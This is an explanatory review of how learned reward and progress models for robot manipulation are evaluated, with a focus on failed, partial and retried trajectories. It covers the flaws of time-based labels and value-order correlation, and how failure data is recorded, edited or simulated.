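# Evaluating learned reward and progress models for robots on failed and partial trajectories

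## What reward, progress and value models judge in a robot's attempt

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by robot arms and grippers, such as picking up, placing, pouring, folding and inserting. A reward model for manipulation is a learned program that takes a video of an attempt and an instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the shelf", and scores how well the behaviour meets the instruction. Engineers traditionally wrote the scoring rule by hand for each task, for example the distance from the cup to the shelf plus a condition for success, so every new task for a general-purpose robot adds more work. Many recent reward models instead build on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video with text and answer in text. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that draw on large pretrained models in this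 way. A progress model is a reward model that estimates how much of the task is complete at each moment, usually from 0 to 1.

### Five attempts at one task

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a blue cup and a red cup on it, and the instruction is to put the blue cup on the shelf. In a clean success, the gripper closes on the blue cup after four seconds and sets it on the shelf after ten. In a success after a retry, the gripper first closes on air, then the arm backs off, aims again, grasps the blue cup at fourteen seconds and shelves it at twenty. In a partial completion, the arm brings the cup to the edge of the shelf by the seventh second, then hovers there, still holding it, until the recording stops at twenty. In a fourth attempt, the cup slips from the gripper at seven seconds and rolls away, but the empty arm continues to the shelf and finishes its motion at ten. The last attempt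 is as quick and smooth as the clean success, but the arm puts the red cup on the shelf.

A trajectory is the recording of one such attempt. *ARS* (2026), which describes a system of VLM agents that check events in robot videos, writes it as τ = (o₀…o_T, a₀…a_T₋₁, l), where o is the camera observations, a is the robot's actions and l is the instruction. Many reward models receive only the video and the instruction. The policy is the program that chooses the actions, now often a large network that maps images and an instruction to the next few movements.

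An expert demonstration is a trajectory in which a skilled operator or policy completes the task with little or no error. A failed attempt ends with the task unfinished, and a partial attempt achieves only part of what the task requires. A suboptimal attempt contains hesitation, errors or retries, whether or not it succeeds. These categories overlap. The hovering arm's attempt was both partial and failed, while the retry was suboptimal and successful. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies suboptimal stretches within successful attempts, such as hesitation while inserting a part, a wrong grasp, or a path that strays off course. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses "suboptimal" differently, for a middle grade between failed and successful, and its example is a robot that drops a marker on the way to the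 pen holder and fails the task.

That dropped marker is a setback, a moment when the robot loses progress it had made. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 two-armed tasks, distinguishes three responses to a setback: the robot carries on without correcting its error, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. The dropped cup above is an example of the first. A setback can also occur in the middle of an otherwise useful attempt. In an example from *ARS*, a simulated robot is told to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. It accidentally switches the stove off, then makes real progress with the pot.

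### Four questions a score can answer

A success detector judges whether the task is done and outputs yes, no or a probability. For the five cup attempts, the correct outputs are yes, yes, no, no, no. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) instead grades the whole attempt from 1 to 5. This kind of judgment requires a view of the end state that decides the outcome, but it need not account for anything that happened earlier.

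A progress model estimates how much of the task is done at each frame, producing a curve over the whole attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder than detecting success. The same image can represent different amounts of progress depending on the instruction and on what happened earlier. For example, when a robot has to shelve several cups, the second grasp may look exactly like the first. The evidence may also arrive late. Often it becomes clear whether the gripper has the cup only when the arm lifts it, and *ARS* uses this to justify looking at later frames before scoring an earlier one. This is possible with a finished recording but not while the robot is moving. Some models avoid an absolute scale by estimating the change between two moments, positive for an advance and negative for a loss. To recover total progress,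 one then has to combine the changes in sequence, and the errors can accumulate.

Ranking two attempts doesn't require a scale. A person can be confident that the clean success beats the dropped cup without deciding whether the drop deserves 0.1 or 0.3. Models that learn from such comparisons commonly give each attempt a utility u and set the probability that A beats B to 1/(1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's, A has a 73% chance of being preferred. The utilities only compare attempts, so a utility of 2 does not mean that the robot did twice as much as in an attempt with a utility of 1.

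What can this policy still achieve? In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error under a reward, the name for this quantity is value. From the present state onwards it is

V^π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

the expected sum of future rewards r when policy π goes on acting, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the only reward is 1, paid when the blue cup reaches the shelf, and γ is 0.99. The cup has just fallen. A policy that retrieves fallen cups nine times in ten, and needs 50 steps to do it, has a value of 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.54. For a policy that manages it once in ten tries the value is 0.06. The scene is identical in both cases and so is the amount of the task completed. Value belongs to a state and a policy together, whereas progress, at least as most papers intend it, belongs to the state and the history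 behind it. (How far a progress score should fall at the drop is a dispute of its own.)

The literature does not use "reward", "progress" and "value" consistently. Liu, Du and colleagues call every model in their benchmark a "robotic value model", including reward and progress models, and many papers use "value" for a progress score between 0 and 1. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore sort models by what their raw output represents, not by its name, and put models with several kinds of output, such as Robometer, in a separate class.

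### Elapsed time as a training label

To learn a progress curve, a model needs a target number for every frame. The easiest way to get these numbers is to label frame t of a T-frame recording t/T, which gives 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end without anyone having to watch the video. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues train Robometer's progress output on this label for expert demonstrations. ReWiND, an earlier reward model, learned by minimising the squared gap between its scores and t/T, with a second term that pushed its scores on artificially spoiled videos towards zero.

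The label is reasonable for a clean demonstration, because a skilled operator wastes little motion and nearly every later frame is closer to completion than the one before. It is still an approximation, since a careful alignment may take three seconds and advance the task very little, while the release finishes the task in a fraction of a second. Recordings also tend to continue after the task is over. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues inspected ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended, and *Event2Reward* (2026) measures time from the first usable frame to the accepted moment of completion and discards what follows. The paper calls the result a numerical proxy for progress, which seems accurate.

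Applied to the other cup attempts, the label goes wrong in a different way each time.

| Attempt | Moment | Label t/T | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 4 s of 10 | 0.40 | Blue cup in the gripper |
| Success after a retry | 14 s of 20 | 0.70 | Blue cup in the gripper |
| Partial completion | 7 s of 20 | 0.35 | Blue cup held at the shelf |
| Partial completion | 20 s of 20 | 1.00 | Blue cup still held at the shelf |
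| Drop without recovery | 10 s of 10 | 1.00 | Blue cup lost, gripper empty |
| Wrong object | 10 s of 10 | 1.00 | Red cup on the shelf |

*UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in time labels. Within one attempt the label can only rise, so it cannot show a slip or a stall. Across attempts the same physical state receives different labels because operators vary in their speed, the length of their pauses and the paths they take to recover, as the two grasps in the table show. The damage is clearest when a training method uses the change in progress over the next H frames to decide which actions were good. With time labels that change is (t+H)/T − t/T = H/T, a constant. In the ten-second drop, every second gets 0.1, including the one in which the cup falls.

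Progress can also fall during successful demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues studied 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding cloth, a task in which a slipping grasp can wrinkle a garment again just after the robot has smoothed it. They re-estimated each frame's progress by averaging the time labels of similar-looking frames in other recordings, and found that 13.4% of frames led into a stretch of declining progress. No one had labelled the true progress in these videos, so the figure depends on how well visual similarity tracks the state of the cloth, but it is still hard to reconcile with progress labels that never fall.

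A model trained on such labels can learn their errors. It may smooth over setbacks, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may use fabric texture or speed of movement to account for differences between labels. The most common test, value-order correlation, will not expose this. It measures how closely scores follow the time order of the frames, so a model that only counts frames gets a perfect result. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues avoid giving failed attempts a false progress curve by leaving most of them without progress labels, and train on comparisons in which an expert demonstration is ranked above a failed attempt at the same instruction. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) takes the more labor-intensive approach of marking the stages of the task and the frames containing errors, so that the training target can fall as well as rise. It releases 3,156 episodes of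 parcel and medicine-bottle handling, more than 15 hours in total, annotated this way.

### Why the recordings are mostly successes

The time label would do less harm if training sets held many failures with better labels, but they do not, partly for physical reasons. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that robots can collect data only in real time and that failures can damage the hardware, while flawed text for training a language model is nearly free to produce. Researchers also collected most existing datasets for imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded actions, so failures would be bad examples. Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, is a main source of training data for reward models, and Lee and colleagues describe it as lacking failure examples.

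According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), teams often discard failed attempts recorded during data collection or give them only a coarse label. Finer labeling takes a lot of work, because someone has to decide whether the task advanced, stood still or slipped back in each part of a muddled attempt.

### What the scores are for, and how to measure their errors

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 learned and hand-written methods for scoring robot behaviour, and note that the scores serve both to evaluate policies and to train them. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected score, so it also pushes the policy toward behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues saw this on a real arm, where the RoboReward model often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong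 object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Scores also help to select recordings good enough to imitate, and to choose between attempts or between candidate actions before the robot executes one. In monitoring, a system raises an alarm or calls a person when the score indicates trouble.

These uses differ in the accuracy they need. Filtering and choosing require only that better attempts score higher than worse ones. A monitor has to detect a failure while it is happening. Liang, Lin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the most demanding use, because training steers the policy towards the situations where motion or elapsed time suggests success but the task is not advancing.

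A failure monitor can be scored with the usual measures of precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If a monitor raises ten alarms and eight of those attempts failed, precision is 0.8. Recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm. If sixteen attempts failed in total and eight of them set off alarms, recall is 0.5. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), here 0.62, and is low if either is low. For graded scores, the standard measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true grades. Predictions of 4, 2 and 5 against true grades of 5, 2 and 3 are off by 1, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is 1.

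F1 depends on which class is being detected and how common it is. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested failure detection on 100 attempts, 70 of which failed, and report that Robometer's F1 averaged 0.81 over seven tasks. A detector that labelled every attempt a failure would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1 on these attempts, giving a pooled F1 of 0.82 for the failure class. Within attempts, advances are more common than setbacks, making up nine in ten of the changes in task state in the 1,117 robot videos that Liang, Lin and colleagues annotated. A model that always predicted "rising" would look accurate, so they compute a separate F1 for the intervals in which progress falls. Robometer's precision on these is 0.181 and its recall 0.263, giving an F1 of 0.214, compared with 0.893 for the intervals in which progress rises.

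## Testing by time order on successful demonstrations

Most published scores for progress models come from successful demonstrations, where the order of the frames can serve as ground truth. *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual measure, value-order correlation (VOC), and a method for estimating progress, Generative Value Learning (GVL). GVL needs no training on robot data because it queries an existing VLM, which was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments.

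### From shuffled frames to a progress curve

GVL takes a sample of frames from one recording and shuffles them. The prompt names the task, shows the first frame separately as the starting scene at 0%, and states that the other frames are in random order. For each one the VLM writes a short description and a completion percentage from 0 to 100. It answers in a single pass, so every percentage depends on all the frames and on the percentages it has already given:

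vₖ = VLM(shuffled frames; v₁, …, vₖ₋₁; instruction).

Putting the percentages back into recording order gives the progress curve.

Ma and colleagues shuffle the frames because, when they supplied them in order, the VLM returned steadily rising progress percentages for almost any video, however badly the attempt went. They suspect this comes from training on ordered video. Shuffling removes the order cue, so the VLM has to judge each frame by its content. They keep the starting frame fixed because many manipulation videos are just as plausible in reverse. A video of a drawer opening, for example, looks like a drawer closing when played backwards, so without a known first frame the VLM would have to guess the direction.

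A test with mismatched instructions supports this explanation. The VLM's scores followed time closely whatever the instruction when the frames were in order, but once they were shuffled, the correct instruction gave the highest VOC on 9 of 13 tasks. Scoring all the frames in one pass also matters. When Ma and colleagues asked about one frame at a time, average VOC on the RT-1 demonstrations fell from 0.74 to −0.08.

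GVL can also include solved examples in the prompt, which are shuffled frames from another recording, each labeled with its percentage. The percentage is again the time label t/T, which the paper uses to define the value of a frame in an expert demonstration. On 250 household tasks for two-armed robots, adding one such example raised the median VOC from 0.12 to 0.37.

### Calculating VOC when an object falls

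For scores v₁ to v_T, numbered in recording order, the formula is

VOC = rank-correlation(argsort(v₁, …, v_T), (1, 2, …, T)).

Here argsort lists the frame numbers from the lowest score to the highest. If the list reads 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T, VOC is 1. A fully reversed list gives −1, and a list unrelated to time gives about 0. The rank correlation is usually Spearman's, which without ties equals

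ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (T(T² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank by time.

Suppose six frames show a robot carrying a cup most of the way to a shelf, then dropping it after the fourth frame. A perfect scorer outputs the true progress.

| Frame (rank by time) | True progress | Rank by progress | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 4 |
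| 4 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 2 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 32, so ρ = 1 − 192/210, or about 0.09. A clock that ignores the video and outputs 1/6, 2/6 and so on gets 1.00. On the first four frames alone, both would get 1.00. The perfect scorer does worse on all six frames because its output reflects the drop.

A stall lowers the score less. Suppose progress runs 0.0, 0.3, 0.6 and then stays at 0.6 for three more frames. If tied frames share their average rank, a model that reports progress perfectly gets about 0.85, while one that only tracks elapsed time again gets 1.00. Ties need an explicit rule. If argsort leaves equal scores in their original order, a model that answers 50% for every frame also gets 1.00. Liu and colleagues assign constant predictions a score of zero.

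VOC also does not account for the size of the scores. If an attempt stops halfway, scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give a VOC of 1.00, and so do scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, even though a score of 1.0 means the task is finished.

### Using VOC to judge the recordings

Ma and colleagues treat a low VOC on clean demonstrations as evidence against the model. Once they trust the model, they instead treat a low VOC as evidence of a poor recording. They argue that retries and redundant motion produce many similar frames, which are hard for the VLM to put back in order.

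"Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners" first applied this test to whole datasets, averaging GVL's VOC over 20 recordings from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment. RT-1 scored 0.74 and Bridge, another collection of human demonstrations, scored 0.51. QT-Opt, which robots collected without a human operator, scored 0.19. DROID, a large household dataset that earlier researchers had found unhelpful for training a policy, scored −0.01. In many of DROID's low-scoring videos, the camera angle missed the robot's motion, or the arm or objects were largely hidden from view. Those low scores reflected a real problem with the footage, but they say little about how well the operators performed.

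The choice of VLM can matter as much as the data. RoboNet scored −0.85 with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT-4o. A VLM that merely fails to order the frames should score near zero, not −0.85. Ma and colleagues attribute a cluster of scores at exactly −1 to refusals and badly formatted answers, and these may account for much of RoboNet's low score with Gemini.

They also used VOC to detect success. On six simulated two-armed tasks, they ran policies that succeeded about half the time and counted every attempt with a VOC of at least 0.5 as a success. With one solved example in the prompt, this rule had an accuracy of 0.75, a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.70. Asking the VLM directly whether the attempt had succeeded gave an accuracy of 0.62. The VOC scores of failed attempts were spread roughly evenly over the whole range, and an even spread from −1 to 1 would put a quarter of them above the threshold.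 A smooth delivery of the wrong cup could pass, for example, because its frames are easy to order and the mistake is only apparent from the instruction.

There is also evidence that VOC predicts whether a model's scores will help in training. Ma and colleagues trained policies on real demonstrations of seven tasks, giving more weight to steps where GVL's score rose more. In ten trials per task, the weighting helped on four tasks, made no difference on one and hurt on two. The two that got worse had the lowest VOC, 0.09 and 0.19. In a separate test on DROID, they used VOC to select 947 of 1,243 demonstrations. Policies trained on the selection succeeded in 20 of 40 trials, the same as with the full set, against 7 of 40 for a random 947. The samples are small, but the results suggest that VOC has some practical value. They don't show whether the scores fall at the right moments in an attempt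 that goes wrong. On that point, the paper offers two videos in which GVL's estimate drops as the gripper pulls away and rises again as it recovers.

### Open models and a different question

GVL's performance depends heavily on which VLM it uses. Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGVL*, repeated the procedure with ten open models and three proprietary ones, using 50 episodes from each of four datasets and 15 shuffled frames per episode. With two solved examples in the prompt, average VOC for five of the models was as follows.

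| Model | NYU door opening | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| MiMo-VL 7B (open) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B (open) | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

Budzianowski and colleagues report that the best open models reach roughly 60–70% of the proprietary models' performance. They also withhold two datasets of fine electronics assembly, one with a human and one with a two-armed robot, so that new models cannot train on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.05 and 0.18 on these datasets with no examples in the prompt, and 0.66 and 0.74 with two examples. A model's VOC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt contained.

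Budzianowski and colleagues also used the scores to look for faults in public datasets. They found vague instructions, such as digging grass and dumping it in a truck with no amount given, and a chess dataset whose camera often recorded nothing useful. In another dataset, the average VOC was high, but the shape of one of the 150 progress curves revealed an abnormal episode. They describe a high VOC as necessary but not sufficient for good data. However, it isn't necessary for recordings with retries, which can be useful for training and still get a low VOC from a perfect scorer.

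Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that open VLMs understand the videos better than GVL's results suggest and that the weak point is writing down numbers. Their method never asks for a percentage. It shows the VLM the video up to moment t, followed by a statement that the video completes the task, and measures the probability that the next word is "True":

rₜ = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction).

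They repeat this for longer and longer stretches of the video to get a curve, then rescale it so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1.

Chen and colleagues built ManiRewardBench to test TOPReward. It has 653 recordings of 130 real-world tasks on four robot platforms. On the 497 successful recordings, TOPReward reached a VOC of 0.942 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. GVL reached 0.316 with the same model, and Robometer, a model trained on robot data, reached 0.858. On 33 selected Open X-Embodiment datasets, TOPReward scored 0.874 and GVL 0.218. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL scored higher, at 0.572 compared with 0.430 for TOPReward. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to the chat formatting that Google's interface requires. Adding chat formatting to Qwen3-VL-8B did cut TOPReward's average VOC on three of the platforms from 0.945 to 0.500.

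The scores of 0.942 and 0.316 are hard to compare because GVL has to reconstruct the time order from shuffled frames, while TOPReward receives stretches of video that grow longer in the correct order. A score that simply rose with the length of the stretch would reach 1.00. Chen and colleagues warn that VOC alone does not test whether a model uses the instruction. When they paired 150 successful videos with wrong instructions, the average raw score fell from −1.68 to −5.04. The score therefore does not depend on length alone, since it would then be the same under any instruction. This test does not show that the score would fall if the robot undid its work, and Liu and colleagues found that the version of TOPReward built on the larger Qwen3-VL-32B tends to keep rising when it should fall.

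ManiRewardBench also contains failures, but the progress test doesn't use them. Annotators marked the start and end of each subtask, in a fixed order with no gaps, so the reference curve can rise faster or slower but never fall. A separate set of failed attempts, all recorded on one platform, tests success detection. Chen and colleagues compared 129 of them with 150 successes and measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). TOPReward reached 0.939 with the smaller Qwen model and 0.965 with the larger one, compared with 0.930 for Robometer and 0.728 for GVL's VOC. The TOPReward figures come from a separate success score, which combines the rise in the model's confidence over the attempt with a direct yes-or-no question about the whole video. They are good evidence that the VLM can recognise a failed attempt,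 but they don't test the accuracy of the progress curve within that attempt.

### How far the time order can be trusted

VOC's advantages are mainly practical. It needs no labels beyond the order of the frames, and it works on any robot and any scale of output. Ma and colleagues used it to run tests on 1,000 recordings from 50 datasets without training a policy for each one. They note that researchers had often judged progress models by eye, from the smoothness of a few curves. VOC also identifies models that cannot put a task's frames in order at all. On clean demonstrations of a task with distinct stages, a result near zero, like those of Gemma 3 4B, is a good reason to reject a model as a source of progress scores.

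A high VOC shows that predicted progress rises with time, which matches true progress only if every later frame is closer to completion than the one before. This condition fails at the first drop, retry or long pause. It can also fail in a flawless attempt at repetitive work such as stirring or wiping, and Ma and colleagues warn that VOC suits tasks whose frames have one natural order. Even where the condition holds, a model can score just as well by counting frames unless the test shuffles them. Shuffling hides the time order from the model, but VOC still scores its predictions against that order, which is the wrong reference for an attempt in which progress falls.

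Later papers often deal with this by narrowing what they test. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) calculates VOC only on clean successes, leaving out failures and successes with retries. *ProcVLM* (2026) also restricts VOC to successes, and tests failed attempts separately by measuring how far the model's highest score is from when a human annotator judged the attempt to have gone wrong. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only expert videos but adds a second correlation for reversed order. These restrictions make VOC valid for the videos it covers. Liang and colleagues note in their survey of reward models that such a score supports a claim about ordering, but a claim about recognising reversals needs videos that contain reversals.

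### Choosing recordings that fit the measure

The choice of trajectories can build the same assumption into a benchmark. The supplement to *SRPO*, a 2026 conference paper on reinforcement learning for robot policies, describes a progress benchmark of 700 successful and 300 failed trajectories. The researchers picked the successes by hand for roughly linear progress and excluded any with significant backtracking, such as a robot dropping an object and retrieving it. They did include changes of camera, lighting and background, which make the set demanding in other ways. Selecting successes this way makes time a fairer reference for progress, but it also removes the successes that would distinguish a model that follows the task from one that only tracks elapsed time.

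The score's Spearman correlation with frame number and the share of steps at which the score rises are the two of the benchmark's five measures that describe the shape of the curve. The other three measure how well the final scores separate successes from failures. On five real-robot tasks, SRPO's reward averaged 0.989 for correlation and 0.978 for the share of rising steps.

The way SRPO calculates the reward helps to explain these figures. For a successful attempt, it feeds progressively longer stretches of the video through a pretrained video model, which turns each stretch into a list of numbers. It then measures how far each list is from the one for the complete video. The closest stretch gets 1 and the farthest gets 0. Since each stretch contains more of the complete video than the one before, the distance is likely to shrink with time whatever the robot is doing. This favours a rising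 curve but does not guarantee a smooth one, as another video model put through the same steps gave erratic scores.

For failures, the reference is a typical successful attempt, and a stretch scores 1 only if its distance from that reference is zero. Every success reaches 1 somewhere by construction, while a failure almost never does, which accounts for part of the separation between them. The supplement also reports an average gap of 169.5 standard deviations between successes and failures, which seems too large. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of that size would require a standard deviation below 0.006. The figure may be in hundredths.

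A model that counted frames and then set its last score to zero whenever the attempt had failed would do well on all five measures. On the successes, its scores would have a perfect correlation and rise at every step, and its final scores would completely separate successes from failures. It would still not locate when any of the 300 failed attempts went wrong.

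## Where failed and partial attempts come from

Researchers obtain failed attempts for training and testing by recording failures on real robots, editing successful videos so that they no longer show the task completed, or making a simulated robot fail on purpose. The source limits what a test can reveal. For example, a successful video cut off before the cup reaches the shelf counts as a failed attempt but shows no mistake, unlike a recording of a robot dropping the cup.

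### Failures recorded on real robots

The most direct source of failed and partial attempts is a policy that is not yet good enough. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a system that ranks general-purpose policies on real robots at several sites and produces failures as a by-product. Its first pool held seven policies for the DROID platform, which uses a Franka arm. An evaluator writes an instruction, and the system runs policies on the same robot from similar starting conditions without revealing which policy is which. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100, with intermediate scores for partial success, and for a pair of attempts also says which was better and why. In the main experiment, evaluators compared two policies and then scored the other five on the same task, so each task has attempts ranging from bad to good.

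The mistakes in these recordings were unplanned, so the recordings are good for testing whether a reward model ranks attempts as a person would. They are less useful for testing a progress curve, because a single score for the whole attempt doesn't show when things went wrong. The failures are also limited to seven policies on one kind of robot.

Recording more attempts of the same sort does not necessarily produce the hard cases. In their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues list motion that has no effect, a wrong destination, and a condition the robot achieves and later loses. They note that a test set sampled from ordinary attempts contains few of these cases. Failures in simple tasks are often obvious. For example, if the gripper misses the object, a model only has to detect that the object never moved.

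Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is another source of recorded failures. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites RoboMIND, a dataset covering several kinds of robot, as an example, and describes such failures as realistic but requiring a lot of human effort. Operators probably make different mistakes from policies. An operator who drops a cup usually sees it and reacts, while a policy may carry on to the shelf with an empty gripper. A test built from operator errors may therefore contain many corrections but few attempts in which the robot continues without correcting its mistake.

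### Three ways to edit a success

Editing existing recordings requires no new robot time. Cutting the clean success from the cup example at four seconds and keeping the instruction produces a partial attempt that ends with the cup in the gripper. A model that gives a full score to any competent movement will score this clip incorrectly. However, every frame still comes from a good demonstration, so the clip cannot test whether the model detects a stall or a drop. On a familiar task, a model could also score the clip accurately by using the task's normal duration.

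The second operation keeps the video but changes the instruction, for example to "put the red cup on the shelf". This tests whether the model uses the instruction. Of the three operations, it most realistically reproduces failures where the robot handles the wrong object, since a robot that smoothly delivers the wrong cup looks much like one that delivers the right cup. It cannot produce a clumsy attempt, because the video still shows skilled motion that achieved the original goal.

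The third operation plays part of the video backwards. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, introduced it because a model trained only on successes may give high scores to the failures it encounters once a policy starts practising, and asking demonstrators to record failures adds to their work. They choose a random frame i in a demonstration of T frames, reverse the k frames before it, and discard everything after it:

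o₁, …, oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁, …, oᵢ₋ₖ.

The target score is t/T up to frame i and (i − t)/T for the t-th reversed frame. In a ten-frame demonstration with i = 6 and k = 3, the targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the reversal starts just after the grasp, the video appears to show the gripper letting go of the cup and backing away. (ReWiND's zero targets apply to separate training examples, in which the video belongs to a different instruction.)

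A model that only counts frames cannot fit these targets, because the ninth frame should score 0.9 in the original video and 0.3 in the rewound one. However, each image keeps the score it had when the video ran forwards, so a model can fit both versions by recognising images. The model is trained only on setbacks in which the scene passes back through its earlier states at the speed of the demonstration, whereas a real cup falls in a fraction of a second and may land somewhere it has never been.

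Some reversed videos are physically impossible, such as nuts flying from a plate back into a cup. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it does no harm, because a policy will never encounter such scenes while learning. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how well a reversed grasp prepares a model for a real drop. Lee and colleagues object that rewinding ignores the content of the demonstration. World Value Models, a later method in the survey by Liang and colleagues, also repeats frames, which imitates a stall.

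### RoboReward's editing pipeline

RoboReward cuts demonstrations and changes their instructions on a large scale. Lee and colleagues take up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment and give every demonstration the top grade of 5. They first use a small language model, Qwen3 4B, to correct the spelling of the instructions. They then use GPT-5 mini to describe the scene, the robot's actions and the final state from one frame per second of video.

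GPT-5 mini uses this description to plan four new instructions under which the same video would deserve grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The instructions may mention only visible objects, and the starting scene must not already satisfy them. Qwen3 writes them out one at a time, and GPT-5 mini checks the set. If the grades are inconsistent, GPT-5 mini rejects the set and the pipeline tries again. For example, a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot would get partial credit under the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" because the robot handled the pepper, but no credit under "clean the pot on the stove".

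To make cut videos, the pipeline ends each successful video at a few fixed fractions of its length, and GPT-5 mini checks the proposed grades against the clips. The check is necessary because the same fraction can correspond to different amounts of progress. By the last cut, one operator may have finished the task while another is still lining up the grasp.

Adding the RoboArena attempts, with their scores converted to the same five grades, brings the total to 54,135 examples. The training set has 45,072, of which 7,337 are from RoboArena, and the test set has 2,831. No task description appears in more than one split. A human annotator reviewed each test example and discarded it if the grade seemed wrong. The annotator could see the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which may have made the annotator more likely to agree.

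### Two readings of the ablation

In an ablation, researchers retrain a model with part of the data or method removed. Lee and colleagues did this with RoboReward's four-billion-parameter (4B) model, keeping the RoboArena attempts and the original successes in every version. The table gives each version's mean absolute error in grades, with the untrained base model for comparison.

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
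|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| All except cut videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No edited negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| None (base model, Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the edits broaden coverage. RoboArena's recorded failures are good, but they all come from one platform and omit many of the ways a robot can fail to carry out an instruction. The edited videos add failures from many robots and scenes, and removing these videos raises the overall error by 0.605.

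The overall test may also favour training on edits because it contains so many of them. Its score averages 23 equally weighted groups, and 22 of them come from Open X-Embodiment, where every failure is an edited one. RoboArena provides 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples but only one of the groups. The overall error therefore mostly measures how well a model grades edits made by the same pipeline that made its training examples. Keeping training and test task descriptions separate stops the model from memorising particular instructions, but it can still learn what the pipeline's edits are like.

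Training without edited negatives raised the model's overall error from the base model's 1.032 to 1.450. Every Open X-Embodiment video in that training set has a grade of 5, so another reason for the high error may be that the model learned to give videos of this kind full marks. If so, the edits help partly by correcting a bias that the unedited successes created. Training a model on RoboArena alone would help separate this correction from any other benefit of the edits.

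On RoboArena, the three trained versions differ by at most 0.016 of a grade. Editing adds nothing measurable, but all three versions had trained on thousands of recorded attempts from the same platform. The result doesn't show whether edits would help a model judge recorded failures from a robot when its training data includes none from that robot.

Some indirect evidence suggests that they would. Lee and colleagues used the larger RoboReward model as the reward for a policy on a WidowX arm. The reward model's training data included edited failures for that arm but no recorded ones. The policy's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% during training. They did not repeat the experiment with a reward model trained without edits, so the contribution of the edits is unknown. Broader coverage remains a plausible explanation, but the drop in overall error is weak evidence for it.

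### Failures made in a simulator

In a physics simulator, researchers can cause a specific failure and know exactly when it happened. Fang and colleagues do this in Isaac Sim, using motion-planning software instead of a learned policy. For each episode, their program places an object and a container at random, considers up to 50 possible grasps, and plans a sequence of reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing. It then disturbs the sequence at a chosen point.

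The program produces a miss by shifting the grasp target so that the gripper closes on air. It produces a fall by adding random rotations while the arm is carrying the object, and a collision by turning off collision avoidance. It can also make the motion jittery by adding noise to the joints throughout the attempt, or let the robot recover from a collision by planning a new path.

These disturbances don't always have the intended effect. A shifted gripper may still catch the object. The program therefore keeps a miss only if the object has barely moved, and a fall only if the robot was clearly holding the object in the air beforehand. It also sets the progress labels by rule, with a target that rises until the miss, fall or collision and then decays. In a recovery, the target drops and then rises again.

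The result is 12,481 simulated episodes with more than 60 objects. Each type has between 2,295 and 2,603 episodes, except recoveries, which have only 255. Real DROID recordings and episodes from two other simulation suites, RoboSuite and LIBERO, bring the full dataset to 26,579 episodes.

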